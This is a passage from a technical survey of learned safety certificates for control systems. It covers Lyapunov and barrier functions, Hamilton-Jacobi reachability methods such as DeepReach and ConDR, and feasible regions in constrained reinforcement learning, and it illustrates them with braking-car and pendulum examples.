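Two missing points hardly matter, but a region of attraction can leave out many more safe states. A car parked 3 m from a wall with its handbrake on is safe, yet it never reaches a parking space 10 m from the wall. An aircraft flying a holding pattern doesn't settle at any point. A certificate that requires convergence to a point would exclude such states.

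The gap between Lyapunov and barrier functions narrows if the target is a set instead of a single point. If a disturbance can add anything between −0.2 and 0.2 to ẋ in the cubic system, the points ±1 are no longer safe, because a small push outwards is enough to start the runaway. Only states with |x| up to about 0.88 remain safe, and from anywhere strictly inside that range the system settles to within about 0.21 of zero. Liu (2020), in *Converse Barrier Functions via Lyapunov Functions*, proves a more general result. If a set of starting states is safe against all disturbances up to some size, then under mild technical conditions there is a Lyapunov function V for convergence to a set, and c − V is a barrier function that works against any smaller disturbance. So for systems with some robustness, Lyapunov functions can in principle certify whatever barrier functions can. However, the proof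 builds the target from all the states the system can reach, which are usually what the engineer is trying to find.

### Enlarging a region of attraction from data

The standard way to get a first Lyapunov function is to approximate the dynamics near the target by a linear system and design a *linear-quadratic regulator* (LQR) for it. This gives a linear policy and a quadratic V, whose level sets are ellipsoids. The stability guarantee depends on having the right model and holds only where the linear approximation is good, which may be a small neighbourhood of the target.

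Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, start from a small region of this kind and enlarge it with measurements, without ever leaving it. They assume a rough physical model and learn its error with a *Gaussian process*, a statistical model that gives each prediction together with an uncertainty, which shrinks near the data. For each state this yields an interval that contains the next value of V with high probability. The algorithm checks the decrease condition with the upper end of that interval:

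upper bound on V at the next state < V(x) − Lτ.

It performs this check only at the points of a grid. The term Lτ accounts for the states between them, where τ is the largest distance from any state to a grid point and L limits how fast the change in V can vary. Suppose V is 0.50 at some grid point, the model predicts 0.42 after the next step with an uncertainty of 0.05, and Lτ is 0.02. The point passes because the upper bound, 0.42 + 0.05 = 0.47, is below 0.50 − 0.02 = 0.48. With an uncertainty of 0.08, the upper bound would be 0.50 and the point would fail.

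The estimated region of attraction is the largest level set of the Lyapunov function in which every grid point satisfies the decrease condition. Within this region, the algorithm finds the state and action about which the model is least certain, excluding actions that might take the system outside the region. It drives the system to that state, takes the action, records the result, updates the model and the policy, and recomputes the region. The current policy is the fallback throughout, since it returns the system to the target from anywhere in the region.

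Under smoothness assumptions on the model error, Berkenkamp and colleagues prove that with high probability an idealised version of the algorithm never leaves the true region of attraction. They also prove that after finitely many measurements it identifies a safe set at least as large as the one a learner would find if it already knew the next values of V to within a small error. Both results are for a given V, so more data will not help if its level sets have the wrong shape.

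Berkenkamp and colleagues tested a practical version on a simulated pendulum whose motor is too weak to recover it beyond a certain angle. The initial model had too low a mass and no friction, so the initial policy pushed too weakly and stabilised the pendulum only near the top. After 50 measurements, the estimated region of attraction for a neural network policy was clearly larger and lay inside the true one, and the pendulum had never fallen. The theoretical uncertainty intervals were too wide to be practical, so the experiment used narrower intervals of fixed width. With these, the decrease condition holds with high probability at each individual state, but the chance that it fails somewhere on the grid may be much higher. The grid also limits the method to systems with few state variables.

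### Training against counterexamples

Chang and colleagues assume known dynamics and learn V and the policy together, so V does not have to be given. A common earlier approach restricted V to polynomials that can be written as sums of squares, which are easy to certify as non-negative. But some very simple systems that converge from every state have no polynomial Lyapunov function of any degree, which is one reason to use a neural network instead.

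Their training loss, the *Lyapunov risk*, is the average over sampled states of

max(0, −V(x)) + max(0, V̇(x)) + V(0)².

Each term is positive exactly when the network violates the corresponding condition. As in the counterexample search for barriers, training alternates with a *falsifier*, a program that searches the whole region for states where V is not positive or does not fall, and adds them to the training set. The procedure stops when the falsifier shows that no such state exists. Its solver never misses a real violation. It sometimes reports a state that violates nothing, but this only adds a harmless training example.

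The policy is initialized with the LQR solution, since random initialization rarely produces a useful result, while the network for V can be initialized randomly. An extra term in the loss penalizes differences in how steeply V rises in different directions. Without it, a level set may touch the edge of the region D in one direction while it is still narrow in another. Chang and colleagues certified considerably larger regions of attraction than LQR or sum-of-squares methods did on tasks such as landing a drone, following a path with a wheeled vehicle and balancing a jointed robot.

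The falsifier skips a small ball around the target, where V and V̇ are so close to zero that rounding errors would matter. *Lyapunov Stability Learning with Nonlinear Control via Inductive Biases* (2025) uses a radius of 0.2 for a pendulum whose angle and angular velocity each ranged from −4 to 4. Chang and colleagues regard deviations inside the ball as physically insignificant. They don't affect safety, because a level set that contains the ball is invariant whatever happens inside it. But the check proves only that the system comes close to the target. Proving that it converges to the target requires a separate argument, for instance from the linear approximation.

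A certified region may also be much smaller than the true region of attraction. In *Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (2021), the certified region for a pendulum controller was the largest level set that fitted inside a chosen box. In simulation, the pendulum also converged from states outside that level set, including some outside the box.

Later work relaxes the assumption of exactly known dynamics. *Neural Lyapunov Control of Unknown Nonlinear Systems with Stability Guarantees* (2022) learns the dynamics with another network and uses a bound on that network's error in the proof, but only for systems with few state variables. *Neural-NPV Control* (2026) considers a pendulum whose motor varies in effectiveness. V depends on both the state and this effectiveness, and the resulting region covers every angle and is much larger than the one from a sum-of-squares method.

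### Bounding accumulated cost

In reinforcement learning, the term "Lyapunov function" can mean something else. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018), in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*, consider tasks in which each state x has a constraint cost d(x) and the expected total cost of a run must not exceed a budget d₀. Their function L is never negative, is zero when the run ends and is at most d₀ at the starting state. Everywhere else it satisfies

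d(x) + (expected value of L at the next state) ≤ L(x).

L(x) thus limits the expected total cost from x onwards, so any cost the policy incurs now leaves less for later steps. Summing the inequality over a whole run shows that the expected total cost is at most the value of L at the initial state, and hence at most d₀.

To construct L, Chow and colleagues begin with a policy that already satisfies the constraint. Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner is allowed an average of two bumps into furniture per 30-step run, and its present policy averages 0.5. That leaves 1.5 bumps unused, or 0.05 per step. L(x) is then the number of bumps expected from x onwards under the present policy, plus 0.05 for each remaining step, so it equals 2 at the start. A new policy may choose any action that satisfies the inequality, so it can take a faster route past the table legs if the extra expected bumps fit within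 the allowance. The new policy then becomes the starting policy for the next round.

With this method, every intermediate policy meets the budget, at least when L is exact. The more common approach of adding a penalty for violations offers this guarantee only at the end of training. Chow and colleagues also prove that the permitted policies include the best one if the starting policy is close enough to it, a condition they acknowledge is hard to check. On a two-dimensional planning task, they report that their method balanced reward and constraint satisfaction better than existing methods. For large problems, neural networks have to estimate the quantities used to construct L, and the guarantee then holds only as far as those estimates are accurate.

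L does not prove convergence, and in general it does not describe an invariant set. It has to fall only on average, so a single step can raise it. For example, a vacuum cleaner that averages two bumps per run may have ten in one of them. The exception is a budget of zero. From a state where L is zero, the inequality forces the present cost and the next value of L to be zero with probability one. The states with L = 0 therefore form a safe invariant set, but a budget of zero leaves no slack to share out.

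### Value functions of sets

A suitable value function, which adds up a cost along the entire future trajectory, describes the region of attraction exactly, whereas neither LQR nor a trained network is guaranteed to find all of it. *Safe and Robust Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Systems* (Serry, Fitzsimmons and Liu, 2026) constructs a value function that also accounts for constraints and disturbances. The region it describes contains all the states from which the system converges to a target set and stays within its constraints, whatever the disturbance.

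From a single starting state, different disturbances lead to different next states, so Serry and colleagues follow the whole set of reachable states, R₀, R₁, R₂ and so on. Their value function is

V = Ψ(R₀) + Ψ(R₁) + Ψ(R₂) + …,

where Ψ multiplies two numbers. One grows with the distance from the target to the farthest state in the set. The other becomes infinite if any state in the set touches or crosses the limits of the constraints. The sum is therefore infinite if some disturbance causes a violation. It is also infinite if the reachable sets do not shrink towards the target. In a discrete-time version of the cubic system, the point x = 1 stays at distance 1 forever, so its sum diverges although it is safe. The states with a finite value make up exactly the safe and robust region of attraction. For training, Serry and colleagues use 1 − e^(−V), which lies between 0 and 1 and equals 1 outside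 the region.

Following sets simplifies learning because earlier value functions required finding the worst disturbance at every step, which is a hard optimisation problem in itself. Here the value of a set is Ψ of that set plus the value of the next set. The network receives each set as a short list of numbers, such as the centre and half-widths of a box. Training penalises the network for violating the value equation and for deviating from values estimated with 1,000 to 3,000 random disturbance sequences per state. Because the learned value function is only approximate, a verifier then checks the decrease condition, starting from a small ellipsoid around the target that conventional analysis has already certified. This ellipsoid also covers the region that Chang and colleagues' falsifier skips.

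Serry and colleagues compared networks trained with and without disturbances on three systems: a model of two connected power generators, an artificial system that converges slowly, and a rod with limits on its angle, speed and torque. When disturbances were absent, the networks trained without them gave the larger certified regions. When disturbances were present, those networks could not be certified at all on the generators or the rod, while the networks trained with disturbances gave the largest regions on all three systems. Optimised ellipsoids also remained valid throughout. Verification took less than a minute per system on a powerful graphics processor, but none of the systems had more than three state variables.

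In these examples the policy is fixed. *Set-Based Value Function Characterization and Neural Approximation of Stabilization Domains* (Serry, Sivaranjani and Liu, 2026) adapts the method to find all states from which some control within its limits reaches the target. The sum now uses the reachable state closest to the target at each step. The closest states at different steps may require different controls, so choosing controls that decrease V is guaranteed to reach the target only under extra conditions. On two small systems, the estimated regions were much larger than the ellipsoids, but these results are supported by a grid search rather than a formal proof. The method does not yet handle constraints on the state.

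### Combining Lyapunov and barrier conditions

An engineer who wants both safety and convergence can also use a separate function for each. A *control Lyapunov function* is a function V such that, at every state except the target, some allowed control makes V decrease. For control-affine dynamics, this condition is linear in u, like the CBF inequality. Kushwaha and Biron give a quadratic program for each condition, and a single program can include both. The two conditions can conflict, just as two barrier conditions can, even where each could be met on its own.

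Suppose a small robot can move in any direction, its target is at the origin, and a round obstacle with a radius of 1 m is centred 2 m to the east. The robot stands 3 m east of the target, touching the far side of the obstacle. If V is the squared distance to the target, V falls only if the robot's velocity has a westward component, which the barrier condition forbids. No control satisfies both conditions, however strong the motors are. The usual remedy is to enforce the barrier condition strictly and to allow but penalize violations of the Lyapunov condition. The robot then stays safe, but it can remain stuck behind the obstacle forever.

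A better V would measure distance along a route around the obstacle, but this cannot remove the problem completely. On a loop of starting points around the obstacle, the route must switch somewhere from passing on one side to passing on the other. Under a continuous policy, nearby starting points lead to nearby routes, so the starting point at the switch cannot reach the target by either side. Like the points ±1 in the cubic system, it can be safe forever without converging. In other cases the target itself is unsafe. With cruise control set to 30 m/s behind a lorry travelling at 20 m/s, the Lyapunov condition requires acceleration while the barrier condition soon requires braking, and no choice of V satisfies both.

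A *Lyapunov-barrier function* replaces the pair with a single function that decreases towards the target, is at most c on the certified set and is above c at every failure state. The proof at the start of this section applies directly, and no conflict between conditions can arise when the controller runs, because only one condition remains. The difficulty is finding the function, and Liu describes satisfying both kinds of condition together as technically challenging. The value function that Serry, Fitzsimmons and Liu learn is of this type because it decreases towards the target and takes its maximum value of 1 at every failure state. It also equals 1 at states that are safe forever but never converge, so its level sets exclude them.

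## Reachability value functions

Barrier and Lyapunov functions are certificates, and one system can have many of them. Two engineers working on the braking car might arrive at the barriers d − v²/10 and d − v²/5. Both are valid, but they describe different safe sets. Hamilton-Jacobi reachability removes this choice. Once the dynamics, the control limits and the safety margin ℓ are fixed, there is exactly one *safety value function*:

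V(x) = max over all control signals of (min over all t ≥ 0 of ℓ(x(t))).

The reachability value function V is defined like the V^π that So and colleagues learn, but for the best possible control instead of a given policy π. V(x) is non-negative exactly when some control keeps the constraint margin non-negative forever, so the states with V(x) ≥ 0 form the maximal safe set.

Full braking is the best control for the car, so V = d − v²/10 whenever the car is moving towards the wall. At 8 m from the wall and 10 m/s, V is −2 m because the car needs 10 m to stop.

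Changing the margin ℓ changes the value function but not the safe set. For example, replacing ℓ = d with ℓ = d³ changes the value from d − v²/10 to (d − v²/10)³, which has the same sign at every state. For a fixed margin, the value function is unique, which helps with learning because a trained network has one correct function to match and its error at any state is well defined.

### The disturbance as an opponent

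Wind, other vehicles and modelling errors also affect the machine. Reachability analysis treats them as a disturbance that always takes the most harmful value within known bounds. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines the robust value as the result of a game in which the controller maximises the worst future margin and the disturbance minimises it. The disturbance can depend on the controller's actions so far, but not on its future actions.

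For example, if any stretch of the car's road may be wet, V is the wet-road value, d − v²/8, as if the whole road were wet. Real roads are rarely wet along their whole length. Ganai, Gao and Herbert (2024) warn in *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* that planning for the worst case can be excessively conservative.

### The recursion and the differential equation

In discrete time, the worst margin from now on is either the present margin or the worst margin from the next state onwards. Writing w for the disturbance and x′ for the next state, this gives

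V(x) = min{ℓ(x), max over u of min over w of V(x′)}.

To compute V, a solver starts with V = ℓ and applies the right side repeatedly. After k passes, V(x) is the best achievable worst margin over the next k steps. For the car at 8 m and 10 m/s, the value is 8 with no look-ahead, 3.6 with half a second, 0.5 with one second, −1.4 with one and a half, and −2 from two seconds on, when the car has stopped. If the solver ran only enough passes to look one second ahead, it would wrongly label this state safe because the value would still be positive.

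The states from which the system must enter the failure set within a horizon T, under the worst disturbance and whatever the controller does, form the *backward reachable tube*. The tube grows with T, and the states outside it shrink towards the maximal safe set. Many papers report the tube instead of the safe set. (If the target is a goal, the same term means the states from which the system can reach it.)

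In continuous time the recursion becomes a differential equation, the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs variational inequality:

min{ℓ(x) − V(x, t), ∂V/∂t + max over u of min over w of ∇V · f(x, u, w)} = 0, with V(x, T) = ℓ(x).

Neither term inside the outer minimum may be negative, and at least one must be zero. The first term keeps V from exceeding the present margin. The second is the rate at which V changes under the best control and the worst disturbance. Where V is below ℓ, the smallest margin is still ahead, and V stays constant until the system reaches it. Over a long enough horizon, V stops depending on t and the time derivative becomes zero. For the car without disturbances, the first term is then v²/10 and the second is the maximum of v(u/5 − 1) over u, which is zero under full braking.

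V often has kinks, for instance where the best route past a pillar switches from left to right, so it satisfies the equation only in a weaker sense, as a *viscosity solution*. *Contract2Reach* (Lee, Lee et al., 2026) gives conditions on the dynamics and the margin under which V is the only viscosity solution over a finite horizon.

The value function also supplies the emergency policy that a switching filter needs. This policy applies the control that achieves the maximum in the equation (Bansal and Tomlin, 2020, *DeepReach*).

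### What a grid costs

Classical solvers store V at the points of a grid, such as the earlier one with 10¹² points for six state variables. A computer that updates a billion points per second takes about 17 minutes for one pass over that grid, and a full solution needs many passes. A seventh variable raises the time per pass to about 28 hours. Bansal and Tomlin put the practical limit at five dimensions, and *Unifying Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Solanki, El-Hajj and colleagues, 2026) puts it at roughly six. Researchers have reached seven dimensions with very coarse grids, but Bansal and Tomlin report that numerical errors then build up quickly.

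Even when a grid is small enough to compute on, the result is only an approximation. Tabbara, Badr and Sibai (2025), in *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems*, point out that ordinary solvers do not account for the error between grid points, so the computed safe set may contain unsafe states. Their method bounds where each action can take the system from anywhere in a cell, uses this to compute a lower bound on V that holds throughout the cell, and splits the cells it cannot classify. They tested it on systems with up to five state variables.

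### The discounted recursion

Reinforcement learning avoids the grid because it updates the value only at sampled states. But the recursion above is a poor training target because, like the rule for V^π, it has false solutions in which the value is the same very low number everywhere. A grid solver avoids these by starting from V = ℓ, but a network starts from random weights and may converge to any of them.

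Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues, in *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets*, had already introduced a discounted version of the problem. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, then brought discounting into reinforcement learning. Without disturbances, their recursion is

V(x) = (1 − γ)ℓ(x) + γ min{ℓ(x), max over u of V(x′)},

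where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. This makes the update a *contraction*, meaning that it brings any two guesses for V closer together. Suppose two guesses differ by at most 10. Taking the maximum over u, or the minimum with ℓ, cannot increase the difference, and multiplying by γ reduces it. With γ = 0.9, the guesses differ by at most 9 after one update and 8.1 after two. Every starting guess therefore leads to the same solution, and the false constant solutions disappear.

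Each update needs only samples of states, actions, margins and next states, so the learner does not need a model of the dynamics. Fisac and colleagues checked the learned values against analytic and numerical solutions on small problems. They then learned safe sets and policies for simulated systems with up to 18 state variables, three times as many as grid-based methods can handle. But the contraction proof applies to exact updates, which a neural network only approximates.

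Discounting also changes the answer. Suppose the present margin is 2, the best next state has a value of −1, and γ = 0.6. The undiscounted recursion gives −1, since failure is unavoidable. The discounted one gives

0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × (−1) = +0.2,

so a doomed state looks safe. The exact discounted value is never below the true one, because the update replaces part of a minimum with ℓ, which is at least as large. The error in the exact solution is therefore always on the dangerous side.

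The error also accumulates over many steps. For the car at 8 m and 10 m/s, with 0.1 s steps, the true value is −2, but the discounted value is about +2.8 with γ = 0.9. With γ = 0.99 it is −1.3, which has the right sign, but the boundary at 10 m/s is still 9.3 m from the wall instead of 10 m. A car that starts braking there hits the wall at about 2.6 m/s.

The usual remedy is to raise γ towards 1 during training, which brings the solution closer to the undiscounted value but weakens the contraction. Reducing an initial error a hundredfold takes about 44 updates with γ = 0.9 and about 460 with γ = 0.99. *λ-Reachability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) separates these two effects for a fixed policy. Its training target is the worst margin recorded over a random number of steps, 100 on average in the main setting. The target also includes the network's own estimate at the end of those steps,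 but only with a probability that falls as the number of steps grows. This probability keeps the update a contraction, while using more steps brings the solution closer to the undiscounted value. On simulated and real humanoid robots, the method estimated the boundary and the margins more accurately than the one-step recursion did.

### A discount that keeps the sign

The sign error comes from averaging the present margin with later values. Li, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function*, instead multiply the margin t steps ahead by γ^t. This factor is positive, so it cannot change the margin's sign. They consider *reach-avoid* problems, in which the system must reach a target without breaking a constraint on the way. If r(x) is positive exactly when x is in the target, their recursion is

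V(x) = max over u of min over w of min{ℓ(x), max{r(x), γV(x′)}}.

This is a contraction with a single solution. For every γ between 0 and 1, that solution is positive exactly where the system can reach the target safely, so there is no need to raise γ during training.

The new value function can also be Lipschitz continuous, with a bounded slope, whereas the undiscounted one can jump. In an example from Li and colleagues, a one-dimensional system tends to drift away from zero, and the controller has to push it below −1. Against the worst disturbance, it succeeds from every allowed state below 0.5 and from none at or above 0.5. The undiscounted value therefore drops abruptly at 0.5, which is hard for a neural network to reproduce. Just below 0.5, the controller takes a very long time to succeed, so the factor γ^t brings the discounted value smoothly down to zero. The slope is bounded if γL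 < 1, where L is the largest factor by which one step can multiply the distance between two nearby states. Here L is 1.01, so any γ below about 0.99 is enough. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the smoother function sped up learning.

A small γ also has a drawback, because it shrinks distant margins. With γ = 0.95, a margin 100 steps ahead is multiplied by 0.006, so a small numerical error can change the sign of the value. In practice, this tends to make the set conservative.

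Li and colleagues tested the method on a drone-overtaking task with 12 state variables and a simulated highway task with 10. Under random disturbances, the learned policy succeeded from about 89% of the states sampled from the learned set in the drone task, and from 99% in the highway task. The trained network did not always match the sign of the exact value function, so they certified a subset of the states after training. Every simulated run from that subset succeeded.

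For pure avoidance over an infinite horizon, this kind of discount gives every state that stays safe forever a value of exactly zero, however large its real margin is, because the discounted margins tend to zero. States from which failure is unavoidable still have negative values. *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (El-Hajj, Solanki et al., 2026) proves that a value with this discount is the unique solution of a contractive recursion. But a network that learns this value has to distinguish zero from slightly negative numbers throughout the safe set.

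### Training on the equation itself

Bansal and Tomlin's DeepReach keeps the undiscounted variational inequality and assumes known dynamics. Its network maps a state and a time to a value. Training picks random states and times, evaluates the left side of the inequality with the network in place of V, and penalises its distance from zero, called the *residual*. This requires no correct values of V except at the final time, where V equals ℓ.

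The car example shows how the residual corrects a wrong value function. Suppose the network has learned V = d − v²/20, as if the brakes were twice as strong. When the car is travelling at 10 m/s under full braking, this value falls by 5 metres per second, so the left side of the equation is −5. If the network has instead learned the overcautious V = d − v²/5, the value rises under the same conditions, and the left side is +10. DeepReach penalises the absolute value of the left side in both cases.

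The final condition matters because a constant low value satisfies the rest of the equation. DeepReach first trains the network at the final time, then gradually includes earlier times so that the correct values spread backwards. A later variant builds the condition into the network's formula so that it holds exactly. The residual also contains the gradient of V, which piecewise-linear networks represent poorly, so DeepReach uses sine activation functions. Bansal and Tomlin demonstrated DeepReach on collision avoidance between several vehicles (nine state variables) and on driving through a narrow passage (ten).

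The memory needed now depends on how complicated V is, not directly on the number of state variables. The main weakness is training. Lee and colleagues describe these methods as sensitive to settings such as the learning rate, and *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) reports that DeepReach needs more data to locate the boundary as systems become more complex.

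Contract2Reach, the method of Lee and colleagues, gets a contraction without a discount. It divides the horizon into time slices and works backwards from the last one. In each slice, the value at x is the smaller of ℓ(x) and a weighted average of the value at x in the following slice, which is already known, and the best value reachable by a short movement within the current slice. The second value's weight, β, is below 1, which makes the update a contraction. The two step sizes determine β, which is ½ when they are equal. As both steps shrink, the exact solution of the scheme converges to the true V. Lee and colleagues tested the method on systems with up to 40 state variables. On the two systems where they evaluated the boundary, Contract2Reach's was more accurate than those of the residual-based methods and depended less on the learning rate. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability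 for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (2026) also avoids training on gradients and reports accurate values on problems with up to 80 dimensions.

### ConDR

A network never brings the residual to zero everywhere. DeepReach penalises errors in both directions equally, so the learned value can be too high about as often as it is too low. Only overestimates cause unsafe states to be labelled safe. *ConDR* (Givens, Johnson et al., 2026) instead trains the network to stay below the true value.

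ConDR's network computes the value by subtracting a positive number from the present margin ℓ, so the learned value V can never exceed ℓ. The training target requires V to rise at a rate of at least ε along the best trajectory, whereas the original equation lets it stay constant. The main penalty applies only when the rate is below ε. The learned value therefore remains conservative if the residual error is smaller than ε.

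These two parts alone would reward a network for classifying every state as unsafe, which the network did in a test without further terms. The third part prevents this by requiring that, at each state, either the rate is close to ε or V is close to ℓ. Another, weaker penalty discourages rates above ε.

Givens and colleagues prove that the exact solution of the shifted problem never exceeds the true value and is at most εT below it over a horizon T. For the car, with ε = 0.02 m/s and a horizon of 5 seconds, the value falls by 0.1 m, which moves the boundary at 10 m/s from 10 m to 10.1 m.

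ConDR was tested on four systems. Air3D is a pursuit between two aircraft in relative coordinates, with three state variables, and Air6D is the same pursuit in absolute coordinates, with six. The other two, a group of three cooperating vehicles with nine state variables and a quadrotor with 13, have no adversary. The baselines were DeepReach and MADR, which adds training labels from simulated runs of a predictive controller against an adversarial disturbance. The true values for Air3D came from a grid with 81 points per dimension. They also apply to Air6D because only the relative positions and headings matter. A grid of the same resolution for the quadrotor would need about 6 × 10²⁴ points.

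| System | Method | Unsafe states called safe | Safe states called unsafe | States with learned value at or below the true one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air3D | DeepReach | 0.22% | 0.59% | 66% |
| Air3D | MADR | 2.66% | 0.21% | 44% |
| Air3D | ConDR | 0.09% | 0.71% | 96% |
| Air6D | DeepReach | 1.23% | 0.32% | 47% |
| Air6D | MADR | 1.96% | 0.40% | 53% |
| Air6D | ConDR | 0.06% | 0.65% | 99% |

ConDR made the fewest dangerous errors and the largest number of cautious ones, as intended. On Air3D, four of its five training runs had no dangerous errors, so the average comes entirely from the fifth.

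An engineer could also make DeepReach more conservative by raising the threshold its value must reach for a state to count as safe. Givens and colleagues compared the two methods at thresholds that gave equal rates of dangerous error. On Air3D, ConDR's unsafe set was slightly smaller than DeepReach's, so it ruled out fewer states for the same error rate. On Air6D, the two sets were almost the same size, which suggests that raising DeepReach's threshold would have worked about as well as ConDR there.

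Each learned value function also served as a safety filter that took over when the value was no longer positive. The next table gives the share of runs that ended in a collision. The runs began some distance from the failure set, but nobody had checked that every start was safe, so some collisions may have been unavoidable.

| Filter | Air3D | Air6D | Three vehicles | Quadrotor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
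| None | 26.5% | 18.2% | 15.5% | 8.5% |
| DeepReach | 8.3% | 11.8% | 12.6% | 8.1% |
| MADR | 21.9% | 13.2% | 12.2% | 7.9% |
| ConDR | 4.7% | 9.6% | 4.2% | 5.2% |

ConDR's filter intervened about as often as the others, except on the quadrotor, where it intervened in 1.4% of steps, compared with 0.6% for DeepReach's filter. The margin ε also compensated for errors in the model. When Givens and colleagues made the pursuer faster and the evader slower than the filter assumed, the collision rate stayed roughly level until the relative change in speed reached about ε, then rose.

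This training does not guarantee that the learned set is safe. The theorem applies to the exact solution of the shifted problem, but the trained networks violated the required inequalities at 1% to 3% of sampled states. Some runs also ended in collisions despite starting from states that are safe under the true values. On Air6D, ConDR's filter failed in 2.1% of runs from such states against a simple pursuer and in 7.8% against a pursuer that used a learned strategy.

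Givens and colleagues also prove that lowering the learned value by a fixed amount makes the safe set sound, but the proof needs a bound on the violation at every state. They estimated the bound from 200,000 samples, so with high confidence it holds on 99% of the sampled region, but it may not hold on the remaining 1%. Every experiment used a horizon of one time unit, so even a perfect result would cover only that period, whereas the maximal safe set requires safety forever.

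## Feasible regions in constrained reinforcement learning

The safety value function describes what the best possible control can achieve, but a machine has to run the policy it has. Suppose the car's brakes can now slow it at 10 m/s², so that it needs 5 m to stop from 10 m/s. A state 8 m from the wall at that speed is in the maximal safe set. A half-trained policy that brakes at only 5 m/s² needs 10 m to stop, so it hits the wall from the same state.

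*Constrained reinforcement learning* trains a policy to collect as much reward as possible without breaking safety constraints. In the older theory, which developed around model predictive control, feasibility is a property of the optimisation problem that the controller solves at each step. This works because the controller only applies solutions of that problem. A neural network policy is not restricted to such solutions, and for much of the training it is only partly trained, so it may output an unsafe action even when a safe one exists. Yang and colleagues therefore argue that feasibility is a property of the state, the policy and the constraint that the algorithm enforces, taken together.

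The distinction matters when an engineer has to repair a failure. If the car crashed because the policy did not satisfy the constraint, more training may help. If the policy satisfied the constraint at every step until it reached a state where no action could, the constraint is flawed, and more training will not fix it.

### Real-time and virtual-time constraints

The *real-time constraint* comes from the task. It requires ℓ(x) ≥ 0 at every step, forever, and the designer of the algorithm cannot change it. No algorithm can check infinitely many future steps one by one, so the designer substitutes a *virtual-time constraint* on a finite number of predicted steps:

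g(x₀) ≥ 0, g(x₁) ≥ 0, …, g(xₙ) ≥ 0.

Here x₀ is the present state, x₁ to xₙ are predicted states, and g may take a different form at each step. Virtual time is the time inside the plan or the training computation, and real time is the time in which the machine moves. The designer can choose any virtual-time constraints, as long as the one at the present step is at least as strict as the real-time constraint.

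For the car, the simplest choice is to require d ≥ 0 for the next n steps, which Yang and colleagues call a pointwise constraint. The designer could also impose the CBF inequality on the next step, or require the next state to have a non-negative reachability value.

### Initial and endless feasibility

Yang and colleagues define two kinds of feasibility, each for a state and for a policy:

- A state is *initially feasible* if some policy satisfies the virtual-time constraint from it.
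- A policy is *initially feasible* in a state if that policy satisfies the virtual-time constraint from it.
- A policy is *endlessly feasible* in a state if it is initially feasible there and in every later state to which it leads.
- A state is *endlessly feasible* if it is initially feasible and all later states are too, whichever initially feasible policy the controller applies at each step.

The last definition is strict because several policies may satisfy the constraint, and which one the algorithm picks depends on the reward.

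Suppose the car moves in steps of 0.1 s, with constant speed within each step, and the constraint requires d ≥ 0 now and for the next two steps. At 3 m and 10 m/s, the state is initially feasible, since even a coasting car is still 1 m from the wall after two steps, but the car cannot stop before the wall. At 8 m and 10 m/s, full braking is endlessly feasible, but the state is not, because the constraint also permits coasting. After 0.7 s of coasting, the car is 1 m from the wall and no amount of braking can satisfy the constraint. Starting further back does not help, because the constraint still permits coasting at 10 m/s until the car is too close to stop.

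For any policy, the endlessly feasible region lies inside the initially feasible region, which lies inside the constraint set. The endlessly feasible region also lies inside the maximal safe set, because the policy keeps the system within the real-time constraint from every state in that region.

An optimal policy satisfies the virtual-time constraint wherever any policy can, since it solves the problem wherever a solution exists. It is therefore one of the policies that the definition of an endlessly feasible state covers. Writing π* for the optimal policy, this gives

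endlessly feasible states ⊆ endlessly feasible region of π* ⊆ maximal safe set.

The designer wants a constraint that makes the outer two sets coincide, because the optimal policy is then safe from every state that any policy could keep safe. Checking endless feasibility directly requires checking every permitted policy at every future step. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend constraints for which initial feasibility implies endless feasibility, so that only initial feasibility needs checking.

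### Why a weaker constraint keeps fewer states safe

Constraint A is weaker than constraint B if every policy that satisfies B also satisfies A. Weakening a constraint can only add initially feasible states, because a state is initially feasible if at least one policy satisfies the constraint from there. A state is endlessly feasible only if every permitted policy keeps the system safe, and a weaker constraint permits more policies, including ones that coast for too long. Yang and colleagues prove that, for constraints weaker than the real-time one, the initially feasible region grows outwards from the maximal safe set and the endlessly feasible region shrinks inwards from it as the constraint gets weaker.

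This ordering holds only for constraints weaker than the real-time one. Making a constraint stricter than that still shrinks the initially feasible region, but the endlessly feasible region may grow or shrink. Tightening can remove the unsafe policies that kept a state out of the endlessly feasible region, or it can make the state itself infeasible.

### Feasibility functions

A *feasibility function* F replaces infinitely many real-time constraints with one number per state. The states with F(x) ≥ 0 form a region in which the system can stay safe forever. Yang and colleagues classify these functions by how they achieve this.

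Some functions F, such as barrier functions and safety indices, describe a control invariant set. The virtual-time constraint then requires the next state to remain in that set. Other functions aggregate constraints over time, so that for a given policy π, F(x) is non-negative exactly when π never violates a constraint from x onwards. One example is the worst future margin under π, which was used earlier to turn a policy into a barrier.

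Invariant sets suit systems with known dynamics and few state variables, although the state-action barriers described earlier don't require a model. Aggregated constraints satisfy recursions like those in reinforcement learning, so an algorithm can learn them from samples. In theory, they can also recover the maximal safe set.

An algorithm can impose an aggregated constraint during training in two ways. It can require F(x) ≥ 0 for the policy it is optimising. Initial and endless feasibility then both describe exactly the maximal safe set, but F changes whenever the policy does. Alternatively, the algorithm can fix F from an earlier policy and require F ≥ 0 at the current and next states. This is simpler, but it limits the feasible region to states where the earlier policy was safe, so the algorithm must repeat the process to enlarge the region.

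### Counting violations and counting down to them

Two aggregated functions need only a signal c(x) that equals 1 if x violates a constraint and 0 otherwise. Both measure danger, so zero means safe, and putting a minus sign in front makes them fit the definition of F. The *cost value function* adds up discounted violations:

C(x₀) = c(x₀) + γc(x₁) + γ²c(x₂) + …

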